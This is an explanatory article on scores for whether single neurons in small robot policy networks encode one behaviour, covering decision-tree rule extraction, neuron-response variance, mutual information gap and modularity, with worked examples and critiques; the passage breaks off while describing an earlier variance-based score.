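# Measuring whether single neurons in a small policy network encode one behaviour: concentration, mutual information gap and modularity

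## Small policy networks and the idea of one neuron for one behaviour

A policy network is a neural network that repeatedly takes in what an agent observes and outputs the agent's next action. The agent may be a robot arm, a car or a simulated body. Many policy networks are too large for anyone to follow the computation from input to output, but some have only a handful of neurons in the layer just before the action. In these smaller layers, one can ask whether each neuron stands for something a person could name, such as "recover from a slip". Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) measured this with three numerical scores in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, and Wang and colleagues presented a revised version at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2023. Two of the scores come from machine learning research on disentangled representations,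 which studies whether separate parts of a network's internal representation match separate properties of the data.

### A pendulum and four neurons

The simplest task in these experiments is a standard simulated one. A rigid pendulum turns on a motorised joint, and the policy has to bring it upright and hold it there while using little energy. The pendulum's state consists of its angle θ, which runs from −π to π and is 0 when upright, and its angular velocity θ̇, which is positive when the pendulum turns clockwise. The network receives cos θ, sin θ and θ̇ as inputs and outputs the torque at the joint.

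Wang and colleagues compared several architectures on this task and inspected a layer of four neurons in each. The simplest is a fully connected network in which three inputs feed ten neurons, which feed four neurons, which feed a single output. The neural circuit policy (NCP) has layers of the same sizes, but its wiring is sparse and its four inspected neurons, called command neurons, also feed into one another.

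A rollout is one run of the trained policy in its environment, recorded step by step. For the pendulum there were 100 rollouts of at most 100 time steps each, so up to 10,000 time steps in all. At each time step, every inspected neuron outputs one number, its response z. The only neuron data used to compute the scores are these responses, which form four columns of numbers, one per neuron.

A behaviour is a recurring way of acting, such as swinging clockwise through the lower right. For scoring, it is a variable that is true or false at each time step. A command neuron would be a clear case of one neuron for one behaviour if it held one steady value whenever the pendulum was swinging this way and another steady value whenever it was not, and did not vary with anything else the pendulum did.

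### Why small networks, and why few neurons are not enough

Robots often have little computing power on board, so a small controller is practical. It is also easier to inspect, which matters because a robot near people can hurt them, and an engineer who wants to know why it acted as it did has fewer neurons to look at. Wang and colleagues list three ways to get a small policy: choose a recurrent network with few, densely connected units, train a large network and prune it, or start from a sparse design such as the NCP. Pruning can remove 95% of the parameters, but they cite work in which pruning on that scale left networks more fragile under disturbance. They favour the NCP, which two of them, Hasani and Rus, helped invent, and this is relevant when comparing architectures.

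Even a network with only four neurons can be hard to interpret. An engineer could plot the four responses alongside the pendulum's motion, but this is slow and may reveal nothing, because a behaviour need not be encoded in any one neuron. If each neuron took only two values, there would still be 2⁴ = 16 possible joint patterns, and a behaviour could correspond to one of them without being identifiable from any single neuron.

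In response, Wang and colleagues propose that each neuron should learn an abstraction tied to one specific strategy for one part of the task. In their example of a walking robot, one neuron follows the gait cycle, its value changing with the phases of the step, and another accounts for recovery from slipping. In an appendix, they hypothesise that a strategy must sit within a single neuron for people to interpret the policy better. This hypothesis is about what would make a network readable, and it leaves open whether training produces such neurons. They warn that behaviours may spread over many neurons in an entangled way, which is why they want a measurement.

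The gait example also shows that the phrase "one behaviour" is imprecise. A neuron that follows the whole gait cycle follows both stance and flight. Whether it encodes one behaviour or several depends on how finely we divide behaviour, and the scores depend on that choice too.

### Bits, and three properties of a code

To say that a neuron "carries" a behaviour one needs a unit. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable that takes the value x with probability p(x),

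H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Mutual information, written I, is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If a friend always reports the toss correctly, the report removes all of that uncertainty, so the toss and the report share 1 bit of information. If the friend misreports one toss in ten, at random, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the toss and the report share 0.53 bits.

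In a policy, the behaviour corresponds to the coin and the neuron's response to the report. A behaviour that occurs at a tenth of the time steps has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so a neuron's response can carry at most that much information about it.

With this unit in hand one can describe how a set of neurons (a "code", in the literature on disentanglement) relates to a set of factors, the properties that vary across the data. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, name three properties:

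- **Modularity:** each neuron conveys information about at most one factor.
- **Compactness:** each factor is associated with only one neuron, or a few.
- **Explicitness:** a simple rule, for instance a linear one, recovers the value of the factor from the code.

*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020), a review of the available metrics, notes that some authors call modularity "disentanglement" and compactness "completeness".

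Two neurons are enough to show how modularity differs from compactness. Let A be 1 when the pendulum is to the right of upright and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 when it turns clockwise and 0 otherwise. Suppose each is 1 half the time, independently of the other. The table shows invented codes and the mutual information in bits, calculated by counting the four equally likely cases.

| Responses | I(z₁;A) | I(z₁;B) | I(z₂;A) | I(z₂;B) | Modular | Compact | Explicit (linear rule) |
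|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = A, z₂ = B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| z₁ = A, z₂ = A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | no | A only |
| z₁ = 2A + B, z₂ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | yes | A only |
| z₁ = A + B, z₂ = A − B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | no | yes |

When both neurons copy A, each encodes only one behaviour, so the code is modular. It is not compact, because A occupies two neurons, and it does not encode B at all. When z₁ = 2A + B and the second neuron is silent, the code is compact because each behaviour is encoded in exactly one neuron, but it is not modular because that neuron encodes both. The four levels of z₁ also show why explicitness needs a separate check. A is true at levels 2 and 3, which one threshold can separate from 0 and 1. B is true at levels 1 and 3, which no single threshold can separate from 0 and 2, even though z₁ holds the full bit about B.

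The code with z₁ = A + B and z₂ = A − B is hard to interpret from single neurons. Half the time z₁ is 0 or 2, which determines A. Otherwise z₁ is 1 and A is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so z₁ carries half a bit about A. The same calculation gives half a bit for every other pairing of z₁ or z₂ with A or B. Yet z₁ + z₂ = 2A and z₁ − z₂ = 2B, so the next layer can recover A and B with its ordinary weights and compute any torque it could have computed from the tidy code in the first row. Training for good control therefore does not favour the tidy code. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result, that without further assumptions, unlabelled data cannot be used to distinguish a model with separated factors from an equivalent one in which every factor is mixed into every dimension.

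The number of neurons also limits how closely a code can match one neuron to one factor. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) points out that a code with more active neurons than factors cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact, because at least two neurons must encode the same factor. A small policy is more likely to have too few neurons. If it has four neurons for ten behaviours and each neuron encodes only one, at least six behaviours have no neuron.

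### The case for groups of neurons

Some researchers doubt that one neuron per factor is a good target. Ridgeway and Mozer count modularity and explicitness as defining features of a disentangled code, but not compactness. They give the example of an object's orientation. A single number from 0° to 360° is compact, but it puts 359° and 1° at opposite ends of the scale although the two orientations are nearly the same. The pair (sin θ, cos θ) keeps similar orientations close together but needs a second dimension. The pendulum has such an angle, and its observation already gives it as a cosine and a sine. Ridgeway and Mozer also worry that a network forced into a minimal code may get stuck during training, whereas redundancy leaves many equally good solutions to find. Carbonneau and colleagues add that a single dimension is unlikely to describe factors such as facial expression.

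Theoretical work on the brain partly supports both sides. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in linear codes of independent factors, each neuron is selective for at most one factor if responses cannot be negative and the network keeps its total activity as low as possible. The reason is that neurons that mix factors need larger offsets. Suppose two independent factors e₁ and e₂ each range from −a to a. A neuron that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ can fall as low as −1.4a, so it needs a constant offset of 1.4a to stay at or above zero. A neuron that carries e₁ alone has the same variance but needs an offset of only a, so it uses less activity.

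The theorem supports modularity, but it doesn't limit how many neurons can encode the same factor, because four copies of a neuron at half the activity have the same total squared activity as one neuron at full activity (4 × ½² = 1). Its conditions also don't fit the pendulum policy well. The fully connected version uses tanh neurons, whose responses can be negative, and a controller that pushes the pendulum towards upright makes angle and velocity depend on each other. Whittington and colleagues expect mixed codes where the factors of a task are entangled. So there is no general reason to expect one neuron per behaviour in a small policy, and whether a particular policy comes close has to be measured.

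### What a policy lacks: known factors

Research on disentanglement developed using images for which the value of every underlying factor is recorded. For example, one of the data sets that Ridgeway and Mozer used consists of small pictures of video-game characters that differ in seven factors (body, arms, hair, gender, armour, greaves and weapon), which give 672 distinct identities. Many scores, as Locatello and colleagues describe them, start from a table of the mutual information, or some other measure of association, between each factor and each dimension of the code. They then reduce the table to one number, typically by comparing the largest entry in a row or column with the second largest.

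Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models on eight data sets and found that, even when the true factors are known, different metrics do not always agree on what counts as disentangled. *Measuring Disentanglement* points out that these metrics all assume the factors are independent, which is often untrue of real data. In a set of fruit pictures, for example, colour depends on the type of fruit. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) adds that the strict definition of disentanglement often applies only to toy data sets with predefined factors.

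A policy has no known ground-truth factors to compare its neurons with. Nobody labels the time steps of a rollout with "recovering" or "stabilising", and before training nobody knows which behaviours will emerge. Behaviours listed after training are likely to overlap. Wang and colleagues give the example of moving forward at high speed and moving forward at low speed. A neuron that carries information about one will carry some about the other, however cleanly it works. In place of ground-truth factors, they use rules that decision trees extract from the responses of the inspected neurons, so the neurons are measured against rules derived from their own responses.

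They compute three scores against that yardstick. Neuron-response variance measures concentration, meaning how little a neuron's response varies within one behaviour, so lower variance is better. The mutual information gap, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image models, measures compactness by comparing how much information the two most informative neurons carry about each behaviour. A larger gap between them means a higher score. The modularity score, taken from Ridgeway and Mozer, measures how far each neuron's information is confined to a single behaviour. Wang and colleagues corrected the last two scores for overlap between behaviours.

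None of the three scores measures explicitness directly. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) makes the same criticism of modularity-centred metrics in general. For the code with z₁ = A + B and z₂ = A − B, the original, uncorrected versions of both information scores are zero, the lowest possible value, although the next layer can recover both behaviours by adding and subtracting z₁ and z₂.

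## Extracting behaviours from neuron responses with decision trees

Wang and colleagues derive their behaviour labels from the neurons. For each inspected neuron, they look for regions of the world's state where its response stays roughly constant, and they treat each region as one behaviour. They find these regions with decision trees, a standard machine learning model that predicts through a series of yes-or-no threshold tests.

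### The algorithm

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect rollouts of the trained policy, recording the state of the world alongside the observations, actions and neuron responses. State and observation can differ. The driving policy in these experiments receives camera images, but its recorded state consists of quantities such as speed and distance from the lane centre.
2. For each neuron, fit a regression tree that predicts the response from the state. The fitting procedure searches all state variables for the threshold that best separates high responses from low ones, splits the time steps there, and repeats the search within each part. A part that it splits no further is a leaf, which predicts the average response of its time steps.
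3. Read each route from the top of the tree to a leaf as a logical rule, joining its thresholds with "and". This is a decision path, and it is true at a time step when the state meets all its conditions.
4. For each neuron, train a second classifier in the opposite direction, from the response to the decision path.
5. Pool the decision paths of all neurons into one set. Its size is K.

The second classifier lets an engineer turn a neuron's response into a readable rule. This is useful because a working robot often can't measure the true state, whereas its neurons' responses are always available. In the first version of the work, *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) describe the link between a tree's predicted response and its path as one-to-one. But actual responses scatter around the predictions, so the ranges of two paths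 can overlap, and the classifier can't reliably identify the path from a response in the overlap.

The mutual information gap and the modularity score treat every path in the pool as a factor, so they relate each neuron to other neurons' paths as well as its own. Neuron-response variance uses only a neuron's own paths.

The trees have a depth of at most 3, and therefore at most 2³ = 8 leaves, and each leaf must contain at least 10% of the data. Pruning then removes splits that reduce the mean squared error by less than a threshold per added leaf. This threshold is 0.003 for the pendulum and the driving task and 0.001 for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state variables. Each task uses 100 rollouts, which last up to 1,000 time steps for HalfCheetah and up to 100 for driving. The second classifier is also a tree of depth at most 3, but its leaves must contain at least 1% of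 the data and its pruning threshold is 0.01. These settings affect both the rules and the scores.

### Command neuron 3 on the pendulum

One of the trees that Wang and colleagues print, for command neuron 3 of the NCP on the pendulum, has five paths. Angles are in radians, and positive angles lie to the right of upright.

| Path | Rule | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ̇ ≤ −0.33 | turning anticlockwise, at any angle |
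| 1 | −0.33 < θ̇ ≤ 0.44 | nearly still, at any angle |
| 2 | θ̇ > 0.44 and θ ≤ −1.31 | turning clockwise, low on the left |
| 3 | θ̇ > 0.44 and −1.31 < θ ≤ 1.44 | turning clockwise, around upright |
| 4 | θ̇ > 0.44 and θ > 1.44 | turning clockwise, low on the right |

Suppose the pendulum is at θ = −2 and turns clockwise at θ̇ = 1. The velocity is above 0.44 and the angle is below −1.31, so path 2 is true: the pendulum is at the lower left and rising. At θ = 2 with the same velocity, path 4 is true and the pendulum is falling. Anticlockwise motion has a single path at every angle. Wang and colleagues conclude that this neuron developed fine-grained strategies for clockwise motion. They also report that the neurons roughly divide the state space into quadrants and concentrate on different parts of it.

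The boundary between paths 2 and 4 partly reflects the choice of coordinates. At the lowest point of a swing the angle jumps from π to −π, so a pendulum turning clockwise passes from path 4 to path 2 although its physical state has hardly changed. The network receives cos θ and sin θ, which have no such jump. A neuron that responds steadily as the pendulum swings clockwise through the bottom would still produce two paths, and so add two factors to the pool for one behaviour, because no single set of "and" conditions on θ covers both sides of the jump.

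The other three command neurons have two, four and four paths, so this network's pool has K = 15. One path of neuron 1 is printed only as "conflict", meaning that its conditions contradict each other. The fitting can't produce a path that no state satisfies, because each leaf must hold a tenth of the data. Rounding is a more likely cause. One path in the driving trees is printed as κ ≤ 0.00 and κ > 0.00, where κ is the curvature of the road, which looks like two close thresholds rounded to the same value. On the pendulum, the lost path would cover a very narrow band of angles near −0.07. A policy that holds the pendulum almost still, slightly off upright, could easily spend a tenth of its time there.

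### What follows from the construction

Every neuron whose tree splits adds at least two factors to the pool, so there are always more factors than neurons. For example, the tree for command neuron 0 splits once, at θ̇ = 0.33, which gives the paths θ̇ ≤ 0.33 and θ̇ > 0.33. Each path is true exactly when the other is false, so the neuron carries the same amount of information about both. We would ordinarily say that this neuron follows one property, but it is informative about two factors in the pool.

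Larger trees have a milder version of this problem. Exactly one path of each tree is true at any time step, so if path 2 of neuron 3 is true, its other four paths must be false. The factors are therefore dependent even within a single neuron, and the correction for overlap has to account for this as well as for dependence between neurons.

A tree may also fail to split at all. In the driving task this happened to one neuron in the NCP and to one in each of two standard recurrent networks, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM). The tree then has a single path with no conditions. This path is true at every time step, so its entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits and no neuron can carry information about it. The mutual information gap divides by the entropy of each factor, which gives 0/0 here, and the published formula does not cover that case. Wang and colleagues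 counted the empty path when they measured the size of explanations. Including it, the NCP's printed driving trees have 33 paths, and 33/8 = 4.125 matches the reported average of 4.12 paths per neuron. Excluding it would give 32/8 = 4.

They interpret an unsplit tree as a sign that the neuron isn't sufficiently correlated with any state variable, and removing that neuron from the NCP didn't change driving performance. But the tree could also be unsplit because the neuron's response varies too little. A split can't reduce the mean squared error by more than the variance of the response, so with a pruning threshold of 0.003, a neuron whose responses have a standard deviation below √0.003 ≈ 0.055 loses every split, however closely it follows the state. This holds unless the responses are rescaled before fitting, which the published settings don't mention.

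The 10% minimum excludes rare behaviours. In 10,000 pendulum steps, a behaviour that takes up fewer than 1,000 of them cannot have a leaf of its own and merges with something else. This is a drawback if the aim is to find neurons that respond to accidents. Yet Wang and colleagues describe two leaves of a HalfCheetah neuron as failure modes, "early touchdown" and "forward flipping". They support these names with the runner's average progress after time steps in each leaf, compared with its progress after all other time steps:

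| Average reward for forward progress | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After early touchdown | 5.405 | 5.414 | 6.048 | 6.730 |
| After all other steps | 6.235 | 6.233 | 6.031 | 5.813 |
| After forward flipping | 7.145 | 6.431 | 5.392 | 4.998 |
| After all other steps | 5.360 | 5.794 | 6.425 | 6.664 |

The table also reveals how common the two leaves are, although Wang and colleagues do not make this calculation. Let a be the share of time steps in the first leaf and b the share in the second. Both comparisons cover the same rollouts, so they must give the same overall average. For one step later and four steps later this means:

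5.405a + 6.235(1 − a) = 7.145b + 5.360(1 − b)

6.730a + 5.813(1 − a) = 4.998b + 6.664(1 − b)

The solution is a ≈ 0.24 and b ≈ 0.38, which fits the figures for two and three steps later to within 0.001. The runner would then spend about 62% of its time in "failure modes" while making good progress, so these leaves look more like ordinary phases of a bounding gait. The tree supplies only thresholds, and a person naming a leaf can easily misinterpret it.

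The method extracts the factors from the same neurons it scores, so a missing behaviour cannot lower the scores. If no neuron responds to a behaviour that matters for the task, no tree contains it. The factors also differ between architectures. On the pendulum, the printed trees give 15 factors for the NCP and 21 for the fully connected network, so a difference in score can come from the factors as well as from the neurons. However, a list of behaviours written in advance would leave out any that nobody had thought of, and a neuron that followed a useful category missing from the list would appear to mix behaviours.

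Large layers produce long lists of rules. Wang and colleagues applied their method to a Decision Transformer, a larger policy model that treats control as sequence prediction, and inspected 128 of its neurons. To shorten the list, they propose fitting trees to the principal components of the responses, the weighted combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation. Ten components explain 82% of the variance. The resulting factors would no longer belong to individual neurons, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether they would carry as much information as the original ones.

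### Two checks on the extraction

Decision path accuracy measures how well the paths predicted by the second classifier match the actual state. At each time step, the classifier predicts a path from the neuron's response alone. The score is the fraction of that path's conditions that the actual state meets, averaged over time steps and neurons.

Logic conflict measures how often the paths inferred from all the neurons, taken together, contradict each other, so a lower score is better. For example, if the path inferred from one neuron implies a ≤ 3 and the path inferred from another implies a ≥ 4, no state satisfies both.

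The table gives both for the pendulum, averaged over five training runs. ODE-RNN and CfC are recurrent networks based on differential equations. The constant-guess column is an added calculation. If a neuron has n paths, a classifier that ignores the response and always names the most common path is entirely right on at least 1/n of the time steps. Dividing 1 by the average number of paths therefore gives an accuracy that such a classifier is sure to reach.

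| Architecture | Paths per neuron | Path accuracy | Sure minimum for a constant guess | Logic conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 5.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| GRU | 4.90 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| LSTM | 4.75 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| ODE-RNN | 4.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| CfC | 4.70 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| NCP | 3.45 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These accuracies are low. Even for the NCP, more than half of the inferred conditions do not hold in the actual state, and the LSTM's 0.24 is barely above what a constant guess is guaranteed to score without partial credit. Accuracies are higher on the other tasks, ranging from 0.48 to 0.59 for HalfCheetah and from 0.52 to 0.62 for driving.

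The classifier can have low accuracy even when the regression trees are good. Suppose a neuron responds strongly when the pendulum is upright and equally weakly on either side. Its tree needs three leaves, for left, upright and right, and may predict the response very well. But the classifier cannot tell left from right, because the response is the same for both. The three scores take their factors from the regression trees, so they could still be valid if the classifier is poor. An engineer who wanted to read a robot's behaviour from its neurons, however, would need an accurate classifier. Neither check measures how much of a neuron's response its regression tree accounts for, which would be the most useful thing to know about the factors.

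Wang and colleagues suggest that logic conflict may arise because the policy failed to learn compatible strategies across neurons or because the interpretation contains errors. The way the trees are constructed supports the second explanation. At any time step, the true state satisfies one path in every tree, so those paths can't contradict each other. A conflict therefore means that the classifier has chosen at least one path that the state doesn't satisfy.

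A low conflict rate can also come from redundancy, since neurons that all respond to roughly the same property rarely conflict. This is the opposite of giving each behaviour its own neuron. The CfC has the lowest conflict rate on the pendulum, and Wang and colleagues found that its trees overlap heavily. In the printed example, three of its four neurons split close to θ = 0 and none uses the velocity.

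### Single time steps and chosen variables

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that each rule in their trees describes a single time step. Most of the networks they compare are recurrent, so a neuron's response can depend on what happened earlier. If a neuron responds differently to the same angle and velocity depending on the previous swing, the tree puts both cases in one leaf and the difference looks like noise. They suggest using temporal logic, whose rules can refer to the order of events, or decision trees that handle time.

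People also choose the state variables in advance. For driving there are six: speed, heading, sideways and lengthwise deviation, heading error relative to the lane, and road curvature. The network's input is images, so a neuron might respond to a shadow or the edge of a lane marking, which no variable describes. Its tree would then fail to split, or would split on whichever variable correlated with that feature. Wang and colleagues propose estimating how much information the observation and the chosen variables share, or extracting the variables from the observation.

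### Other sources of behaviour labels

One way to avoid circular factors is to fit a tree to the policy's actions. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained trees and other small programs to imitate whole policies, mapping states to actions, to obtain readable controllers. They did not study neurons, but the leaves of such a tree could serve as behaviours defined by what the agent does. All architectures on a task could then share one set of factors from a single reference policy. The small programs almost always matched the original policies on simple control tasks but fell well short on average on simulated robots, so a compact list of behaviours may not exist for harder tasks.

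Kohler and colleagues also found that imitators did worse when they learned only from states that the original policy visited. Wang and colleagues' trees learn from such states too. This is not a problem when the trees' rules describe recorded rollouts, but the rules may not hold after a disturbance pushes the robot into a new state.

Labels can also come from measurements of motion. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), Li and colleagues record each neuron's activity alongside kinematic attributes, which are measurements of the body's movement. They convert both into frequency spectra and compare the dominant frequencies, so a neuron can match even if its activity leads or lags the movement. For each attribute, they select the neuron with the smallest average discrepancy and hypothesise that it is the "motor primitive" for that attribute. This approach uses whole stretches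 of time, and its labels don't depend on the neurons. However, it always selects one neuron per attribute, even if the runner-up is almost as good, so it assumes the one-to-one match that the mutual information gap is meant to measure.

People can also define the concepts themselves. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines such concepts into logical formulas and finds one that fits each neuron. It measures fit with Jaccard similarity, the number of states where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where either holds. In a lunar landing game, neuron 19 matches "left leg and right leg both touch the ground" with a similarity of 0.984. Neuron 41 reaches 0.999 with a formula that covers high altitude or high velocity.

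A decision path contains only "and", so a tree would divide neuron 41's active states among several paths, and the neuron would appear to respond to several behaviours. Under the formula, which contains "or", it appears to be an almost perfect detector of one compound concept. Jaccard similarity can also be high for an uninformative formula. If a neuron is active in 95% of states, a formula that is always true scores 0.95.

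*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) identifies clusters of neurons rather than single neurons. It compares which neurons are active together across sets of states labelled through safety verification and explanation methods. This approach suits policies that spread a behaviour over a group of neurons.

*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the smallest recent example, a policy that plays the video game Pong at expert level with only three active neurons in the inspected layer. The labels are the agent's actions (up, down or no movement) and its value estimate, which is the future reward the network predicts from the same three neurons. Neurons 42 and 47 distinguish between actions, with Fisher ratios of 0.72 and 0.80. This ratio compares how much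 a neuron's average response differs between actions with how much its responses vary within each action. Neuron 54 has a ratio of 0.014 but a correlation of 0.52 with the value estimate, so the paper classifies it as a value encoder.

Yet switching off neuron 54 reduces the score from +19.4 to +7.4. The paper attributes the drop to the neuron's role in estimating value, but this is doubtful because proximal policy optimisation, the training algorithm used here, uses the value estimate to guide learning and not to choose actions afterwards. If the neuron was switched off in the finished policy, it must have influenced the actions, presumably in combination with the other two. Its response alone predicts almost nothing about which action the agent takes, so a label based on that response misses what the neuron contributes.

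## Concentration: how much a neuron's response varies within one behaviour

A neuron that stands for a behaviour should respond in much the same way whenever that behaviour occurs. Neuron-response variance measures how far the inspected neurons fall short of this. For each neuron, Wang and colleagues take the time steps at which one of its decision paths is true, compute the variance of the response over those steps, and average the results, first over the neuron's paths and then over neurons:

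V = (1/|I|) Σᵢ (1/Kᵢ) Σₖ Var(zᵢ / Zᵢ, over the time steps where path k of neuron i is true)

I is the set of inspected neurons and |I| is its size. Kᵢ is the number of paths in neuron i's tree, zᵢ is the neuron's response, and Zᵢ is a scaling factor that depends on the response's range. A score of 0 means that every neuron's response is constant within each of its paths. In practice, Wang and colleagues sort the responses into N bins, replace each response with its bin index divided by N, and take the variance of the resulting values.

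### Ten time steps by hand

The table shows invented responses from two neurons, with ten bins numbered 0 to 9. Neuron 1's responses range from −0.40 to 0.60, so its bins are 0.1 wide. Neuron 2's responses range from 0.10 to 0.30, so its bins are 0.02 wide.

| Step | Neuron 1: path | Response | Bin | Neuron 2: path | Response | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | −0.40 | 0 | c | 0.100 | 0 |
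| 2 | a | −0.15 | 2 | c | 0.110 | 0 |
| 3 | a | −0.35 | 0 | c | 0.145 | 2 |
| 4 | a | −0.18 | 2 | c | 0.150 | 2 |
| 5 | a | −0.32 | 0 | d | 0.185 | 4 |
| 6 | a | −0.12 | 2 | d | 0.190 | 4 |
| 7 | b | 0.14 | 5 | d | 0.225 | 6 |
| 8 | b | 0.60 | 9 | d | 0.230 | 6 |
| 9 | b | 0.17 | 5 | e | 0.210 | 5 |
| 10 | b | 0.53 | 9 | e | 0.300 | 9 |

While path a is true, neuron 1 is in bin 0 three times and in bin 2 three times. Dividing the bin numbers by 10 gives values of 0 and 0.2. Each is 0.1 from their mean of 0.1, so the variance is 0.1² = 0.01. On path b the values are 0.5 and 0.9, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. Neuron 1's average variance is therefore 0.025. The same steps give neuron 2 variances of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.02. The score for this two-neuron layer is (0.025 + 0.02)/2 = 0.0225.

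Neuron 2's raw responses cover a range only a fifth as wide as neuron 1's, but the scaling removes that difference. This is reasonable, because the next layer can amplify a weak neuron with a large weight.

### What counts as a low score

A response spread evenly over an interval of width w has a variance of w²/12, so a response spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. Cutting the full range into five equal intervals, with one path for each, reduces the variance within each path to (1/5)²/12 ≈ 0.003.

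On the pendulum, the average scores run from 0.0216 for the LSTM to 0.0329 for the GRU. Their square roots show that a typical response lies about 15% to 18% of the neuron's range away from its average for that path. An evenly spread response cut into two halves would score 0.0208, which is better than any of the architectures, although their trees average between 3.45 and 5 paths per neuron. This doesn't prove that the trees fit badly, because a response bunched at both ends of its range can have a variance as high as 0.25 before any split, and reducing that to 0.02 would be a large improvement. The score omits the starting variance, so these cases can't be told apart from the score alone.

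A larger tree can lower the score without any change in the neuron. If an evenly spread response is cut into m equal intervals, one for each path, the score is 1/(12m²), which is 0.021 for two paths, 0.005 for four and 0.001 for eight. A regression tree predicts the average response in each leaf, so its mean squared error is the variance within the leaves. Fitting the tree therefore reduces almost the same quantity that the score measures.

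Wang and colleagues recomputed the pendulum scores with different tree settings. Raising the minimum leaf size from 1% to 20% of the data, which forces the trees to be smaller, increased the variance for all six architectures and more than doubled it for the fully connected network, from 0.0154 to 0.0334. This pruning also changed the order of the architectures. The NCP had the lowest variance with the lightest pruning, came second at the default setting and fell to fourth with the heaviest. This may be because its trees have the fewest paths to begin with, and losing a path raises the score more when there are few. On the yardstick, going from three paths to two adds 0.012 to the score, whereas going from five to four adds only 0.002. Wang and colleagues describe the best-scoring architecture as consistent across settings, and the LSTM does come first in four of the five.

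However, an extra split can raise the score, because the score gives each path equal weight. Suppose a neuron has two paths with variances of 0 and 0.04, which average 0.02. If a new split divides the second path into two paths that each have a variance of 0.035, the tree fits better, but the average rises to 0.023. This effect may explain why the CfC's variance fell slightly, from 0.0272 to 0.0267, when pruning became heavier.

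### What a low variance can hide

Equal weighting also counts rare behaviours as much as common ones. In the worked example, path e covers two of the ten time steps but supplies two thirds of neuron 2's total. Weighting the paths by their time steps would reduce neuron 2's variance from 0.02 to 0.016. If each leaf must hold at least 10% of the data, a neuron with two paths could spend 90% of its time in one and 10% in the other, and each path's variance would still have a weight of one half.

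The score favours neurons that act like switches. A neuron whose response rises in proportion to the pendulum's angular velocity is easy to understand, since a person could read the velocity from it. But its response varies within any range of velocities, so it scores worse than a neuron that jumps between two fixed values.

A neuron can get a perfect score of 0 even if it responds in the same way to different behaviours. The neuron that confused the path classifier did so because it responds equally weakly on either side of upright, but it would still score 0 if its response were steady on each of its three paths. The score also does not compare neurons with each other, so four copies of one neuron score the same as a single copy. This is how the LSTM can be highly concentrated on HalfCheetah and still have a low mutual information gap.

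*Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) notes that variance is more sensitive to outliers than the average absolute distance from the median. An outlier usually increases variance, but with this scaling it can lower the score, because it widens the range by which every response is divided. If one time step out of 10,000 doubles the range of a neuron's responses, the spread of its other scaled responses halves and their variance falls to a quarter.

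For the same reason, a neuron that rarely responds can appear concentrated. If its response is 1 at one time step in a thousand and 0 otherwise, its variance is 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.001. This is below the pruning threshold of 0.003, so its tree never splits and the neuron scores 0.001. That is lower than the lowest average Wang and colleagues report for any architecture, which is 0.0068 for the NCP on the driving task. The score would be the same whether the rare peaks marked an important event or were meaningless.

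A neuron whose response is pure noise can still score well. Suppose the response follows a bell curve and is unrelated to the pendulum, so there is no reason to split its tree. In 10,000 independent draws, the highest and lowest values lie about 7.7 standard deviations apart on average, which gives a scaled variance of about 1/7.7² = 0.017. That is lower than the average of every architecture on the pendulum. With 100,000 draws, the most that the HalfCheetah rollouts could supply, the extremes lie about 8.8 standard deviations apart and the scaled variance falls to 0.013, because more draws give more chances to observe an extreme value.

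The unsplit neuron in the driving NCP is a real example. If the reported average includes this neuron, the variances of the eight neurons add up to 8 × 0.0068 = 0.054, so its variance cannot exceed that. Its response is therefore more concentrated than an evenly spread one, although it has no identified behaviour.

Zhang and Sugiyama tested the extreme case, a code that maps every input to the same value. Their variance-based measure of modularity gave it a perfect 1.00, while the mutual information gap gave it 0. They conclude that a separate score should measure whether a code is informative. Wang and colleagues' formula scales by the neuron's range, which would mean dividing by zero for an exactly constant neuron.

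### Earlier scores based on variance

Research on disentangled images had already used variance in this way. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, proposed a score that works as follows:

1. Choose one factor, such as an object's size, and generate a batch of images in which it stays fixed while all the other factors vary at random.
2. Divide each dimension of the code by its standard deviation over the full data set.
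3. Find the dimension that varies least within the batch.
4. Repeat this for many batches, and let a majority vote decide which factor each dimension stands for. The score is based on how often the least-varying dimension correctly identifies the fixed factor.

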